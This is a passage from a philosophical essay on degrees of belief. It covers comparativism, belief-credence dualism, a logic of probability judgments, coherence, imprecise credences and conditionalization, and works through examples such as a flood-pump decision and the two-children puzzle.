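Perhaps the two descriptions are compatible, as readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit are. *Realism and representations in decision theory* extends Zynda's example and proposes a test for when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. It distinguishes numerical, scalar and structural forms of realism about credences and develops the structural form. If only the structure that both sets of numbers encode is real, the treasurer can have a credence of 0.2 and a degree of 2.8 without contradiction. Both sets of numbers rank heavy rain below its absence and level with the proposition that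 one of 20 given tickets will win a fair 100-ticket lottery.

However, we can also fit her preferences with numbers that change the order. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in heavy rain, and a pound lost on a night of heavy rain matters a quarter as much to her as a pound lost on any other night. Measured in pounds lost on a night without heavy rain, her expected loss is £1,250 with the pumps off and £5,000 with them on. The ratio is one to four, the same as between £2,000 and £8,000 on the original account, and the ratio for any other pair of options is also unchanged. To rule this out, an observer has to assume that a pound is worth the same to her whatever the weather, or ask her.

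### Comparative confidence

Comparativists hold that the basic facts are that an agent is more confident of one proposition than of another, or equally confident of both, and that numerical credences summarise these facts. Stefánsson (2016) holds that comparative beliefs are primitive and psychologically real, whereas numerical degrees are not. Bowen agrees about comparative beliefs and uses them to explain the numbers, a view he defends more fully in a 2026 paper in *Synthese*.

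Comparisons of confidence can yield a number. Suppose the engineer regards all 100 tickets in a fair lottery as equally likely to win. If she is as confident of heavy rain as she is that the winner is among tickets 1 to 70, her credence in heavy rain is 0.7. For this method to work for all her credences, her comparisons must meet certain conditions. They must be transitive, for instance, and if she is more confident of *p* than of *q*, she must also be more confident of *p*-or-*r* than of *q*-or-*r*, where *r* is incompatible with both. If the set of propositions is rich enough, comparisons that meet conditions of this sort determine exactly one probability function.

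The choice of scale is then a matter of convention. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, notes that we could measure confidence from 0 to 100, or by the logarithms of probabilities. He finds comparativism attractive, but thinks its defenders need to say more about what it is to be more confident. He expects the answer to involve dispositions to act, which would bring back some of the difficulty of inferring opinions from behaviour.

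Critics ask what "twice as confident" could mean if there are only comparisons of confidence. Stefánsson (2017), in *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, argues that at least some comparativists can answer. In the lottery example, suppose someone is as confident of a high tide as that the winner is among tickets 1 to 40, and as confident of heavy rain as that it is among tickets 1 to 20. They are then twice as confident of the tide as of heavy rain, because tickets 1 to 40 consist of two separate blocks of 20, and they consider each block as likely to contain the winner as heavy rain is to fall.

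An agent whose comparisons break the conditions is harder for a comparativist to describe. Someone may be more confident that a flood will follow a storm than that there will be a flood, although the first cannot happen without the second. No probability function fits that ordering, but the person is surely quite confident of some things and not of others. Missing comparisons cause less trouble. Titelbaum could not say whether he was more confident in human-caused warming or in the Democrats' defeat, and a comparativist can say that he has no comparative belief about the pair.

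### Why have both?

Comparativism suggests that confidence is real even if the numbers are conventional, but it leaves open whether belief is something further. Dualists hold that people have both beliefs and credences and that neither reduces to the other. They have to explain why a mind would need both, a challenge Mark Kaplan raised in 1996. Jackson's *On the Independence of Belief and Credence* presents it as a dilemma. If acting on our beliefs leads to the same choices as acting on our credences, the beliefs are superfluous. If it leads to different choices, we should go by our credences, because they reflect differences in probability that beliefs do not. Dualists respond by looking for functions that only beliefs can serve and for cases in which the two attitudes diverge.

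### Statistics and eyewitnesses

In Buchak's example of the stolen phone, statistics about men and women give you a credence of 0.91 that Jake was the thief, but many people think you should not believe that he was. Jackson reports that one reason Buchak gives for separating belief from credence is that praise and blame depend on belief. You can resent Jake if you believe he took the phone, but if you are only 91% confident, it would be unfair to blame him fully and strange to blame him at 91% of full strength.

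Martin Smith describes a case where belief seems to persist despite a low credence. A bus hits someone, and a witness who is right 85% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. You believe the witness. Then you learn that the company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town on that day. Suppose there were 2,000 such accidents. Blue buses would cause 100 of them, and the witness would correctly report 85. Other buses would cause 1,900, and the witness would wrongly call 285 of those buses blue. Of the 370 reports of a blue bus, 85 would be correct, so your credence should be about 0.23. Smith thinks you may rationally keep believing that the company was responsible.

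Suppose instead that there was no witness, but the company ran 95% of the buses. Many people would say that you should not believe the company was responsible, although your credence that it was should be 0.95. If they and Smith are both right, you may believe the company was responsible when your credence is 0.23 but not when it is 0.95, so whether you may believe it can't depend only on whether your credence is above a threshold.

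A defender of the threshold can doubt that anyone in Smith's case believes something while having a low credence in it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people given a similar problem about taxis tend to answer with the witness's reliability and ignore how common each kind of taxi is. Someone who keeps the belief about the bus may therefore still have a high credence in it, because they have miscalculated the probability. Dualists need a person who does the calculation, has a credence of 0.23 and still holds the belief. Jackson and Tan, in *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*, reply that this is at least psychologically possible, especially for someone who agrees with Smith that it is the right response.

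The best reply to the stolen phone case comes from the view that belief is credence 1 in a context. In her doctoral dissertation, Jackson herself says that belief responds differently to statistics because of the possibilities that a piece of evidence makes salient. Being told that women also steal phones, though less often, brings to mind that Barbara may be the thief. Clarke or Greco could accept this explanation and add that, because you take seriously the possibility that Barbara is guilty, your credence in Jake's guilt is below 1 and you do not believe it. The case refutes a fixed threshold of 0.9, but it does not show that belief is anything more than a kind of credence.

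### Treating a question as closed

Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder argue that beliefs simplify reasoning. On their account, someone who believes *p* is disposed to treat *p* as true when deciding what to do, unless something prompts them to reconsider. Suppose the station's plan for the night depends on ten things, such as whether the fuel arrives, the power stays on and the crew turns up. Each can go well or badly, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and someone reasoning with credences alone could need a probability for each combination. A board member who takes nine of the ten for granted has only two possibilities to compare.

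Jackson uses this division of labour to explain why stakes seem to matter to belief. When a great deal depends on the brakes, Titelbaum's physicist can keep believing that they work, but she should rely on her credence instead of that belief. Jackson argues that psychological as well as philosophical evidence favours this account. To support dualism, though, an experiment would have to show more than that people consider fewer possibilities when little is at stake or when they are short of time. That finding would also fit the rival view that they temporarily raise some of their credences to 1.

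The rival view is again Clarke's and Greco's. They hold that taking nine questions as closed just is assigning credence 1 to nine answers for the time being, so no further attitude is needed. Dualists can ask what happens to the original credences in the meantime. While the physicist is driving, her credence that the brakes will work is supposed to be 1. If someone offers her a bet at a million to one, she quickly arrives at a lower figure, usually close to the last one. Her mind must have kept that information in some form. If it was kept as a credence, then she had a credence below 1 all along, and her belief was separate from it. If it was kept only as a disposition to form a credence when asked, the reductionist has to explain why that disposition doesn't itself count as a credence.

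Julia Staffel identifies a difficulty for both sides. If people moved between contexts by conditionalizing, that is, by recalculating all their credences as if they had learned that the possibilities they now ignore are false, this could easily take more effort than it saves. She concludes that people must use cruder methods, which can leave their attitudes incoherent. This is a reason to expect some mismatch between what people take for granted and how confident they are, whichever account of belief is right.

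### Believing what one thinks unlikely

Jackson and Tan describe Taylor, who believes that her family and close friends think ill of her. Her only evidence is that they have spoken less lately, and she admits that her move abroad to a demanding job easily explains this. She has a low credence that they think ill of her and knows that she ought not to believe it, but she still does. Philosophers call holding a belief that one considers irrational "epistemic akrasia", by analogy with weakness of will.

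Taylor has a low credence that her friends think ill of her, but she cannot shake off the belief that they do. If belief is high credence, she does not have this belief, and there is nothing irrational about her. According to Jackson and Tan, lowering the threshold until her credence counts as a belief makes the problem worse. Her low credence tells against her belief, so if the two were the same state, that state would tell against itself. Jackson and Tan also consider giving her two credences in the same proposition, say 0.8 and 0.2. It is unclear that anyone can have both at once, and by the threshold rule she would believe both that her friends think ill of her and that they don't. She seems to have only the first belief.

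A reductionist's most promising reply is that Taylor's mind is fragmented. People sometimes rely on different information for different tasks, so one credence may guide Taylor when she wonders whether to phone home, and another when she weighs the evidence. Jackson and Tan object that fragmentation is controversial, and that it makes her look more rational than she is, because her paranoia does not help her with any task. The second objection seems weaker, since a mind could be divided for no good purpose. Taylor's persistent thought could also be a fear that she keeps mistaking for a belief. If she avoids her friends but would bet heavily that they like her, an observer would have grounds to call the thought either a belief or a fear.

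Jackson and Tan also use Taylor against the other reduction, which treats credences as judgments about probability. On that view, her belief would be about her friends and her credence about a probability, so the two would differ in content. They think this misdescribes her experience, since noticing how little confidence she has in *p* does not feel like forming a new belief about something else. They add that hoping for a promotion or fearing an illness presents a proposition as good or bad without adding "good" or "bad" to its content, so credence could present a proposition as uncertain in the same way. A committed reductionist can deny that the contents are the same, and Jackson and Tan concede that they are unlikely to convince one. How a state feels is modest evidence about whether its content includes a probability.

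### Doubting that there are two attitudes

Andrew Moon distinguishes belief from confidence and argues that belief doesn't come in degrees. A person can be more or less confident of something, and can hold a belief more or less firmly, meaning that it would take more or less to make them give it up. But it doesn't follow that they can believe it to a greater or lesser extent. If he is right, "degree of belief" is a misleading name for credence, though someone who agrees with him could still be a dualist or could treat credences as judgments about probability.

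Richard Holton thinks it unrealistic that people, with their limited memory and attention, keep a precise credence in every proposition and revise them all together as evidence comes in. In his account of partial belief, someone who is unsure whether *p* treats both *p* and not-*p* as live possibilities, which requires no number. *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* proposes something similar for confidence, defining it as a feeling about one's own thinking rather than an attitude to the proposition. Comparativists can accept much of Holton's criticism, since they do not think that people have the numbers in their heads. But they do need people to have a fairly stable ordering of propositions by confidence, and these orderings may well be patchy too.

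Schwarz thinks the debate over reduction is confused because it assumes that ungraded beliefs exist. Everyone agrees that desires vary in strength, and nobody asks how these graded desires relate to separate, ungraded ones. We just have an ungraded word, "desire". He suspects that the same is true of "belief", or at least that we can't assume otherwise. We could still ask which credences someone must have for a report such as "she believes that it will rain" to be true, but that is a question about what the word "believes" means.

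Ordinary usage gives Jackson some support. He cites a three-horse race, discussed by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, in which the favourite has a 48% chance of winning. It seems fine to say you believe the favourite will win, and Jackson counts this as belief with a credence below one half. Schwarz could reply that "believe" sometimes just means "think most likely", and that no separate state needs explaining.

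His comparison with desire gives him limited support, because people act on intentions as well as desires. Once the chair has decided to run the pumps, she intends to run them, and this intention is not a matter of how strongly she wants to. Her decision settles whether to run them, so she can go on to think about fuel and crew. Holton models belief on intention in this respect. If a mind needs a yes-or-no state to settle practical questions, it may well need one to settle factual questions too, and "belief" would then name a state of mind rather than being only a word with loose rules of use. Whether human minds contain such a state is partly an empirical question, which intuitions about Taylor and the buses cannot answer.

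### Translating between separate attitudes

If dualism is true, neither reduction works, but credences and probability judgments could still be equivalent. Jackson points out that a dualist can consistently hold that an agent has a credence of *x* in *p* if and only if the agent believes that the probability of *p* is *x*. The two would be distinct states that go together, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer and the temperature of the room. Some dualists think that young children and animals have credences, which help to explain what they do, but no beliefs about probability. In that case, the equivalence might still hold for adults who understand probability.

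Taylor's case, if Jackson and Tan describe it correctly, refutes the equivalence between plain judgments and high credences. It also creates a problem for anyone who records only credences, because Taylor's entry of 0.2 would be the same as that of a friend who has the same credence but lacks the belief. Someone who records judgments can tell the two apart by writing that Taylor "judges that they think ill of her" and "judges it 20% probable that they think ill of her". The two contents are logically consistent, since improbable things can be true. Jackson and Tan would object that her low confidence is not a judgment about a probability, but someone using this record can agree with them and still recover both of Taylor's attitudes from it.

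An agent whose credence conflicts with their own probability judgment is harder to record. After five blacks in a row, a gambler at a roulette table may judge that the probability of red on the next spin is still 18/37, or about 0.49, but be 0.8 confident of red and bet accordingly. If the clerk records his credence as a judgment, he appears to judge red both 49% and 80% probable, and readers of the minutes cannot tell which entry records a credence. She can solve this by reserving a special phrase for credences, such as "probable by his lights". The minutes then omit nothing, but readers need an explanation of the phrase, and the natural explanation is that it reports how confident the gambler is. Schwarz makes a similar point against philosophers who infer a reduction from a successful translation. He is willing to grant that reporting someone's credence in *p* is equivalent to reporting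 a belief that *p* has that probability, but he suspects that we can understand the second report only if we already know what a credence is.

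## Writing credences as a set of probability judgments

The clerk can restate credences as judgments before anyone has settled what a credence is. She needs a rule for writing the entries and a logic for working out which entries can be true together. Under the rule, whenever an agent has a credence of *x* in *p*, the sentence "the probability of *p* is *x*" goes into the set *S* of sentences that the agent accepts:

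*S* = {Pr(*p*) = *x* : Cr(*p*) = *x*}

If the engineer has a credence of 0.7 in heavy rain, 0.4 in a high tide and 0.3 in both, *S* contains three sentences, one for each credence. Anyone can recover her credences from those sentences, so two agents with different credences never get the same set.

Accepting one probability judgment can also commit a person to others. Someone who accepts that heavy rain is 70% probable should accept that it is at least 60% probable and reject the claim that it is 50% probable. She should also accept that there is a 30% probability of no heavy rain, but this follows only if the laws of probability are assumed, so the logic has to include them.

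### A logic of probability sentences

*A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, by Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, introduces a logic for sentences of this kind, and *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, by Halpern and Pucella, restates its language and axioms. A basic sentence compares a sum of probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, with another number. Examples are "Pr(heavy rain) ≥ 0.6" and "Pr(heavy rain) − Pr(high tide) ≥ 0", which means that heavy rain is at least as probable as a high tide. Longer sentences join basic ones with "and", "or" and "not".

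A plain proposition such as "it will rain heavily" appears only inside the brackets, as something that has a probability. A clerk recording Taylor's plain belief about her friends as well as her 20% credence therefore needs a second list or a richer language. The original language also cannot assign a probability to a probability sentence, so it cannot express how confident the engineer is that heavy rain is 70% probable.

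The logic adds four principles about probability to ordinary propositional reasoning and the arithmetic of inequalities:

- No probability is below 0.
- A logical truth has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent propositions have the same probability.
- Pr(*p* and *q*) + Pr(*p* and not-*q*) = Pr(*p*).

The last principle is additivity. For instance, the probability of heavy rain is the probability of heavy rain with a high tide plus the probability of heavy rain without one. None of the principles specifies a kind of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* points out that logics like this one fit all the common interpretations of probability.

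This logic is sound, meaning that we can prove in it only sentences that are true under every probability function, and complete, meaning that we can prove all such sentences. A finite list of judgments therefore leads to a contradiction exactly when no probability function makes all of them true. Pacuit and Sack explain in *Reasoning with Probabilities* why the logic is complete. A list of probability sentences amounts to a system of inequalities, and the axioms let us reproduce each step of a method for checking whether that system has a solution. If it has none, these steps derive a contradiction from the list.

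Suppose a board member judges that heavy rain is 70% probable, that a high tide is 70% probable, and that both together are 30% probable. Any two of these judgments could be true together, but not all three. Nights with both have probability 0.3, which leaves 0.4 for nights with heavy rain only and 0.4 for nights with a high tide only. These three probabilities add up to 1.1, so nights with neither would need a probability of −0.1, which the first principle rules out.

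Fagin and colleagues also show that deciding whether any probability function makes a given sentence true is NP-complete. In the worst case this is no harder than the corresponding problem for ordinary propositional logic, which Halpern and Pucella call somewhat surprising. *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces* proves that the completeness result does not extend to infinite sets of sentences, and traces this to the use of explicit probabilities in the language. For example, someone might accept that the probability of a flood is above 0, but also that it is at most 1/2, at most 1/3, at most 1/4 and so on without end. No probability makes all of these judgments true, but any finite number of them can be true together, so no finite proof can reveal the conflict.

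### Coherence as consistency

An agent with incoherent credences accepts probability judgments that cannot all be true. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain accepts "Pr(rain) = 0.7" and "Pr(no rain) = 0.5". By additivity, the two probabilities must add up to 1, but these add up to 1.2.

The same holds for any finite set of credences. If the credences are coherent, some probability function assigns those numbers, and it makes every sentence in *S* true. If *S* is consistent, then by completeness some probability function makes all its sentences true, and that function assigns the agent's numbers. So the credences are coherent if and only if *S* is consistent.

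Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that credences are beliefs about probability, because this view explains what is wrong with incoherent credences. Suppose someone is very confident that it will rain but less confident that it will rain or snow. This person has made a mistake, even though "it will rain" and "it will rain or snow" are consistent. Philosophers who treat the number as part of the attitude therefore need another explanation of the mistake, and they usually appeal to losing bets or to inaccuracy. If the number is part of the content, the mistake is believing things that cannot all be true. Sarah Moss, whom Buchanan and Dogramaci follow here, compares the traditional Bayesian to a moral expressivist. On some versions of expressivism, judging that stealing is wrong is not a belief with its own content, so it is hard to explain why that judgment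 conflicts with judging that stealing is not wrong.

How much this explains depends on why the probabilities are additive. Halpern and Pucella's logic uses nearly the same sentences, but they read the numbers as upper probabilities, meaning the highest probability that any function in some set assigns, and they replace additivity with a weaker principle. On that reading, 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain are consistent, and together they mean that the probability of rain lies between 0.5 and 0.7. So the two sentences conflict only if "probability" means something additive. Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that anyone who grasps the concept of probability can know principles like additivity without evidence. That is plausible for the chances of dice, but a critic can ask for an argument that the support a confusing body of evidence gives to a forecast is also additive, and that argument may well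 appeal to bets again.

The translation also avoids the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the agent accepts, for each ticket, that it is 99% likely to lose. She also accepts that it is certain that some ticket will win. These judgments can all be true. From her judgments about tickets 1 and 2, she can deduce only that both are at least 98% likely to lose together. She can therefore accept everything that follows from her judgments without contradiction. A rule that accepts claims whose credence passes a threshold below 1 cannot guarantee this. Dietrich and List's theorem does not apply, because it concerns rules that turn a credence in *p* into a judgment about *p* itself.

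### Leaving a judgment out

The rule has so far produced only exact numbers, but the format doesn't require them. An engineer who thinks that heavy rain is between 60% and 80% probable can accept "Pr(heavy rain) ≥ 0.6" and "Pr(heavy rain) ≤ 0.8". She then rejects "Pr(heavy rain) = 0.5", and neither accepts nor rejects "Pr(heavy rain) = 0.7". The clerk must not count a sentence as rejected just because the engineer doesn't accept it. Otherwise the clerk would describe the engineer as rejecting every exact value from 0.6 to 0.8 while accepting that the probability lies in that range.

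Titelbaum's list can just as easily include comparative opinions, such as the sentence that human-caused warming is more probable than its absence, and it can leave out any comparison between the warming and the Democrats' defeat. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, review the case for treating such comparisons as basic. People can often say which of two things is more likely even when they can't put a number on either, and these comparisons seem to be more stable over time than numerical estimates. But a language with only comparisons is awkward to reason in. Ibeling and colleagues show that no finite list of axioms is enough for it, whereas a short and intuitive list is enough once the language allows addition. Allowing addition does not put the problem of checking consistency in a harder complexity class.

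Buchanan and Dogramaci think this flexibility explains why we can rarely introspect an exact credence. The Sherlock Holmes stories describe Holmes as tall without giving his height, so there is no exact height for a reader to discover. Similarly, someone can represent rain as likely without representing how likely. They argue that if a credence were a real magnitude, it should have an exact value, as a tall person's height does, and we should be able to introspect it about as well as we can introspect how much something hurts.

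The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. Carr notes in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* that finite creatures can have infinitely precise blood-alcohol levels. Nobody can introspect those levels either, so a quantity inside us can be exact even if we cannot introspect it. Ranges still leave some excess precision, since "between 0.6 and 0.8" has two exact endpoints that the engineer probably cannot introspect. "Fairly probable" would describe her better, but the logic above contains no such sentence.

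### Comparison with sets of probability functions

Bayesians usually represent imprecise opinions with a set of probability functions. Halpern and Pucella give the example of a bag of 100 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 70 blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each possible proportion yields a different probability function. All of these functions give red a probability of 0.3, but they give blue anything from 0 to 0.7. The judgments "Pr(red) = 0.3" and "every marble is exactly one of red, blue or yellow" together pick out the functions that assign those values. Conversely, we can start with a set of functions and list every sentence that is true under all of them.

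Carr gives a more general translation. She represents a belief state as a set of pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be and a probability function. If the agent judges that rain is 70% probable, the function in every pair gives rain a probability of 0.7. If the agent withholds judgment, the functions give rain different probabilities. The set of functions alone is the usual representation of imprecise credences.

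Decision rules carry over too. If the engineer judges that heavy rain is between 60% and 80% probable, the expected damage with the pumps off is between £6,000 and £8,000. Pumping costs £8,000, so leaving the pumps off is at least as good under every function, and she can vote without an exact credence. If her range is 60% to 90%, the expected damage could be as high as £9,000, and which option is better depends on the function. One rule that Carr mentions, Γ-maximin, selects the option whose worst expected result is best, so the engineer should vote to run the pumps. Another rule permits any option that is best under at least one function, so she may vote either way.

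A list of judgments can still record differences that a set of probability functions cannot. No probability function makes all of an incoherent agent's judgments true, so the empty set represents all incoherent agents, even when their lists of judgments differ. A list can also distinguish someone who has drawn a consequence from someone who accepts the premises but has not yet noticed that it follows.

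Sets of functions have an advantage in representing independence. An agent may have imprecise opinions about heavy rain and about a high tide, but think that neither makes the other more or less likely. This requires Pr(both) = Pr(heavy rain) × Pr(high tide), and the logic of Fagin and colleagues has no sentence that multiplies two unknown probabilities. Ibeling and colleagues find that adding even simple statements about independence makes checking consistency as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which mathematicians conjecture to be harder than NP. Such statements can also require irrational probabilities. Suppose *A*-and-*B* is exactly as probable as not, and the probability of *A* given *B* equals the probability of *B*. Then the square of *B*'s probability is 1/2, so *B* has a probability of 1/√2, about 0.707.

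Carr concludes that, on one theory of the mind, judgments about probability, precise credences and imprecise credences need not differ psychologically. On this theory, we use contents to measure an agent's dispositions, as we use numbers to measure temperature. Choosing whether to put 70% in the content or in the attitude is then like choosing whether to report a bird's velocity or to report its speed and direction separately. If the theory is right, the dispute over reduction has no answer independent of the system of measurement. Carr leaves open whether it is right. The comparison also works only if both descriptions cover the same dispositions. The gambler who judged red 49% probable but bet as if it were 80% probable had two sets of dispositions, so one number could not describe him.

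### Error and incoherence by degrees

Credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain are incoherent, and so are credences of 0.7 and 0.31, but the second pair is much closer to coherence. If an agent used her credences as prices and bought one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, she would be certain to lose 20 cents with the first pair of credences and only one cent with the second. Written as probability judgments, both pairs are simply inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from an inconsistency, including that a flood is certain and that it is impossible, so the logic is no guide for someone who has made a small arithmetical slip.

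The information is still in the list's numbers, so we can measure how far each judgment in a pair must be loosened before the two are consistent. With a margin of 0.1, the first pair becomes "rain is 60% to 80% probable" and "no rain is 40% to 60% probable", which are both true if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The second pair needs a margin of only 0.005. But this measure is an addition to the logic, which does not itself use it.

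Restating a credence as a probability judgment also changes how its accuracy is assessed. A common measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. If it rains, a credence of 0.7 in rain has an error of 0.3² = 0.09, and a credence of 0.6 has an error of 0.16. If it stays dry, the errors are 0.49 and 0.36. The judgments "rain is 70% probable" and "rain is 60% probable" are each true or false, and the weather alone does not settle which. Suppose the evidence made rain 60% probable, and it rains. The credence of 0.7 was then more accurate than the credence of 0.6, but the judgment that rain was 70% probable was false.

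The two standards agree more closely over many nights. If it rains on 70% of nights of a certain kind, a credence of 0.7 on each of them has an average error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a credence of 0.6 has an average error of 0.22. The average error of any credence *x* is the square of its distance from the actual frequency, plus an amount that is the same for every *x*. The best credence therefore equals the frequency. If the probability that the judgment is about also equals that frequency, the true judgment is the one that matches the best credence.

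Near misses still count differently for credences and probability judgments. If the probability of rain is exactly 0.7, a credence of 0.69 is almost as good as one of 0.7, but the judgment that the probability is 0.69 is false, as is the judgment that it is 0.1. An agent who cared only about avoiding false judgments could judge only that the probability is between 0 and 1. A standard for judgments therefore has to reward informativeness as well as truth, or measure how far a false judgment is from the true probability.

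Squared error also provides one of the explanations of coherence that Buchanan and Dogramaci want to replace. Credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have a total error of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it does not. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have lower errors in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72. Unlike the appeal to inconsistency, this explanation includes a measure of how serious the incoherence is. The first pair's error is 0.02 higher than the second's, while the error for credences of 0.7 and 0.31 is only 0.00005 higher than for 0.695 and 0.305.

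### What learning does to the list

When we learn an ordinary fact, we can usually add it to our other true judgments without giving any of them up, but we often have to replace probability judgments. Suppose that at noon a deputy at the pumping station has a credence of 0.3 in heavy rain, and by six o'clock a falling barometer has raised it to 0.7. On the traditional view, one attitude to one proposition has become stronger. On the clerk's list, the deputy has to withdraw "Pr(heavy rain) = 0.3" and accept "Pr(heavy rain) = 0.7", because the two contradict each other. Nearly any news can force changes like this throughout the list, since it makes most propositions at least slightly more or less probable.

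The clerk could avoid the withdrawals by naming the evidence. "Given the noon forecast, heavy rain is 30% probable" and "given the noon forecast and the fall in the barometer, heavy rain is 70% probable" can both be true. The deputy could accept both from the start, and would only have to add "the barometer has fallen". But then a reader can't tell from either sentence alone how confident the deputy is at six o'clock. The reader also has to know which evidence the deputy has, and the deputy may be mistaken about that. Buchanan and Dogramaci therefore do not identify credences with judgments that name their evidence. On their view, the six o'clock deputy should regard the noon judgment as false, however reasonable it was at the time.

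Consistency alone does not determine what the new list should be. The treasurer has credences of 0.45 in a dry night, 0.35 in light rain and 0.20 in heavy rain. If she learns that the night will not be dry, she could accept 0.5 for each kind of rain without contradiction, but conditionalization requires about 0.64 for light rain. To restate conditionalization in terms of judgments, we need to restate her conditional credence, which is her confidence in light rain given that the night is not dry.

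### Conditional credence as belief under a supposition

One option is to write a conditional credence as a judgment about a ratio. A credence of *n* in *q* given *p* becomes "Pr(*p* and *q*) = *n* × Pr(*p*)". The logic of Fagin and colleagues already contains this sentence, since *n* is a fixed number. Buchanan and Dogramaci object that such a judgment is too academic, because Bayesians ascribe conditional credences to everyone and most people have never taken a course in probability. David Lewis's triviality proof refutes the alternative view that a conditional credence is the probability of the conditional "if *p*, then *q*".

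Buchanan and Dogramaci propose instead that a conditional credence is a belief held under a supposition. The treasurer supposes that the night will not be dry and, on that supposition, believes that light rain is 64% probable. People often reason this way, for instance when they suppose that something is true and find that it leads to an absurdity. Buchanan and Dogramaci equally accept describing the state as believing "if the night is not dry, then the probability of light rain is 64%". The 64% is part of the second half of the conditional and does not measure the probability of the whole conditional.

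Conditionalization then becomes an instance of modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*. The treasurer already accepts the conditional, so when she learns that the night will not be dry, she concludes that light rain is 64% probable. If this is right, updating by conditionalization needs no special defence, because it is as rational as any other simple deduction.

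The argument works only if she has learned the premise. Before the news, her credence that heavy rain will not fall is 0.80, so at a threshold of 0.75 she believes it. She also accepts that if heavy rain does not fall, a dry night is about 56% probable (0.45/0.80). By modus ponens, she should then conclude that a dry night is about 56% probable, but she has learned nothing that would change her credence of 0.45. So a belief that falls short of certainty cannot serve as the premise. Modus ponens also does not remove her old judgment that light rain is 35% probable. She has to recognise that it conflicts with the new judgment and give up the old one.

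Other classical rules cause more trouble. Modus tollens lets us infer not-*p* from "if *p*, then *q*" and not-*q*. Before the news, the treasurer accepts that light rain is 64% probable if the night is not dry. She also thinks light rain is 35% probable, and so not 64% probable. By modus tollens she could conclude that the night will be dry, although her credence in that is only 0.45. Seth Yalcin has argued that conditionals about probability are genuine counterexamples to classical rules such as modus tollens.

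Titelbaum's objection uses an old puzzle about reasoning by cases. Arshile has two children, and at least one is a girl. How probable is it that both are? Assume that each child is equally likely to be a girl or a boy, independently of the other. There are then four equally probable families: two girls, an older girl and a younger boy, an older boy and a younger girl, and two boys. The information rules out only the last, so the answer is 1/3. But now consider the following argument:

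1. If the older child is a girl, the probability that both are girls is 1/2.
2. If the younger child is a girl, the probability that both are girls is 1/2.
3. The older child is a girl or the younger child is a girl.
4. So the probability that both are girls is 1/2.

Each premise seems correct, and the form is classically valid, but the conclusion is wrong. A family with two girls falls under both cases, so the argument in effect counts it twice. The classical rule can still fail when the cases do not overlap. The probability that both children are girls is 1/2 if the older is a girl and 0 if the older is a boy, so classical logic would let us conclude that it is either 1/2 or 0. The correct calculation weights the cases by their probabilities. Given that at least one child is a girl, the older is a girl with probability 2/3, so the probability that both are girls is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 =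 1/3.

Titelbaum therefore says that treating conditional credences as beliefs in such conditionals "mangles the logic of conditional credences". Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that the conditionals are part of ordinary language, so everyone has to explain why reasoning by cases fails with them. They think their own view explains this well, because if the conditionals express conditional credences, they must obey the laws of probability, and the step to 1/2 violates those laws. They could also retreat to using beliefs under a supposition without identifying these with beliefs in conditionals, but they see no need to.

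The reply is fair as far as ordinary language goes, but it threatens to make their explanation of coherence circular. They explained that the laws of probability hold for credences because breaking them means having inconsistent beliefs, but the reply uses the same laws to determine which inferences between those beliefs are acceptable. To avoid the circle, they need an independent account of when sentences about probability can be true together. They give one for simple sentences such as "rain is 70% probable", and leave the semantics of more complex constructions to further work.

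The ratio sentences handle the puzzle without changing classical logic. Call the probability that both children are girls *g*. The first two premises become "*g* is half the probability that the older child is a girl" and "*g* is half the probability that the younger child is a girl", so each child is a girl with probability 2*g*. By additivity, the probability that at least one is a girl is 2*g* + 2*g* − *g* = 3*g*. We know that at least one is, so 3*g* = 1 and *g* = 1/3. Few parents think in ratios, but that doesn't matter to a clerk who only wants an accurate record. However, a record written in ratios contains no reason for the treasurer to move from 0.35 to 0.64 when the news arrives, and conditionalization has to remain a separate rule about how one list should follow another.

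## Which probability a probability judgment is about

The logic of probability judgments is the same for several kinds of probability, so a clerk can keep consistent minutes of such judgments without choosing a kind. But anyone who holds that a credence is a probability judgment has to say which kind of probability the judgment is about. It must be a kind for which having a credence of 0.7 in heavy rain always goes with judging heavy rain to be 70% probable.

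### Chance, frequency and the agent's own credence

Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, tests the candidates on an example from Jason Konek. Amy is on holiday and has a credence of 0.5 that a parcel has arrived at her house. She knows that the parcel is either there or not by now, and that the chance it has arrived is therefore 1 or 0, so she rejects the judgment that the chance is 0.5. Lance (1995), in *Subjective probability and acceptance*, makes the same point about the future. Someone who is sure that the present state of the world determines whether it will rain in Syracuse tomorrow will think the chance of rain is 0 or 1, but can still be unsure whether it will rain.

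If probabilities are frequencies, a judgment about the probability of a single event is about the wrong thing, a whole class of events. *Credence* (Moon and Jackson 2020) discusses David Christensen's example of someone with a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated on Friday's test. On the frequency reading, this person believes something like "in a certain class of cases, cheating took place four times out of ten". But they may never have thought about any such class, and the belief would be mostly about other people's tests.

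Suppose instead that "70% probable" refers to the engineer's own credence. Her credence of 0.7 in heavy rain would then be the belief that she has a credence of 0.7 in heavy rain, which is circular as an account of credence. Her opinion would also be about herself, when it should be about the weather. And if the chair and the treasurer gave different probabilities of rain, they would not be disagreeing about the rain, since each could be right about their own credence.

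### Evidential probability

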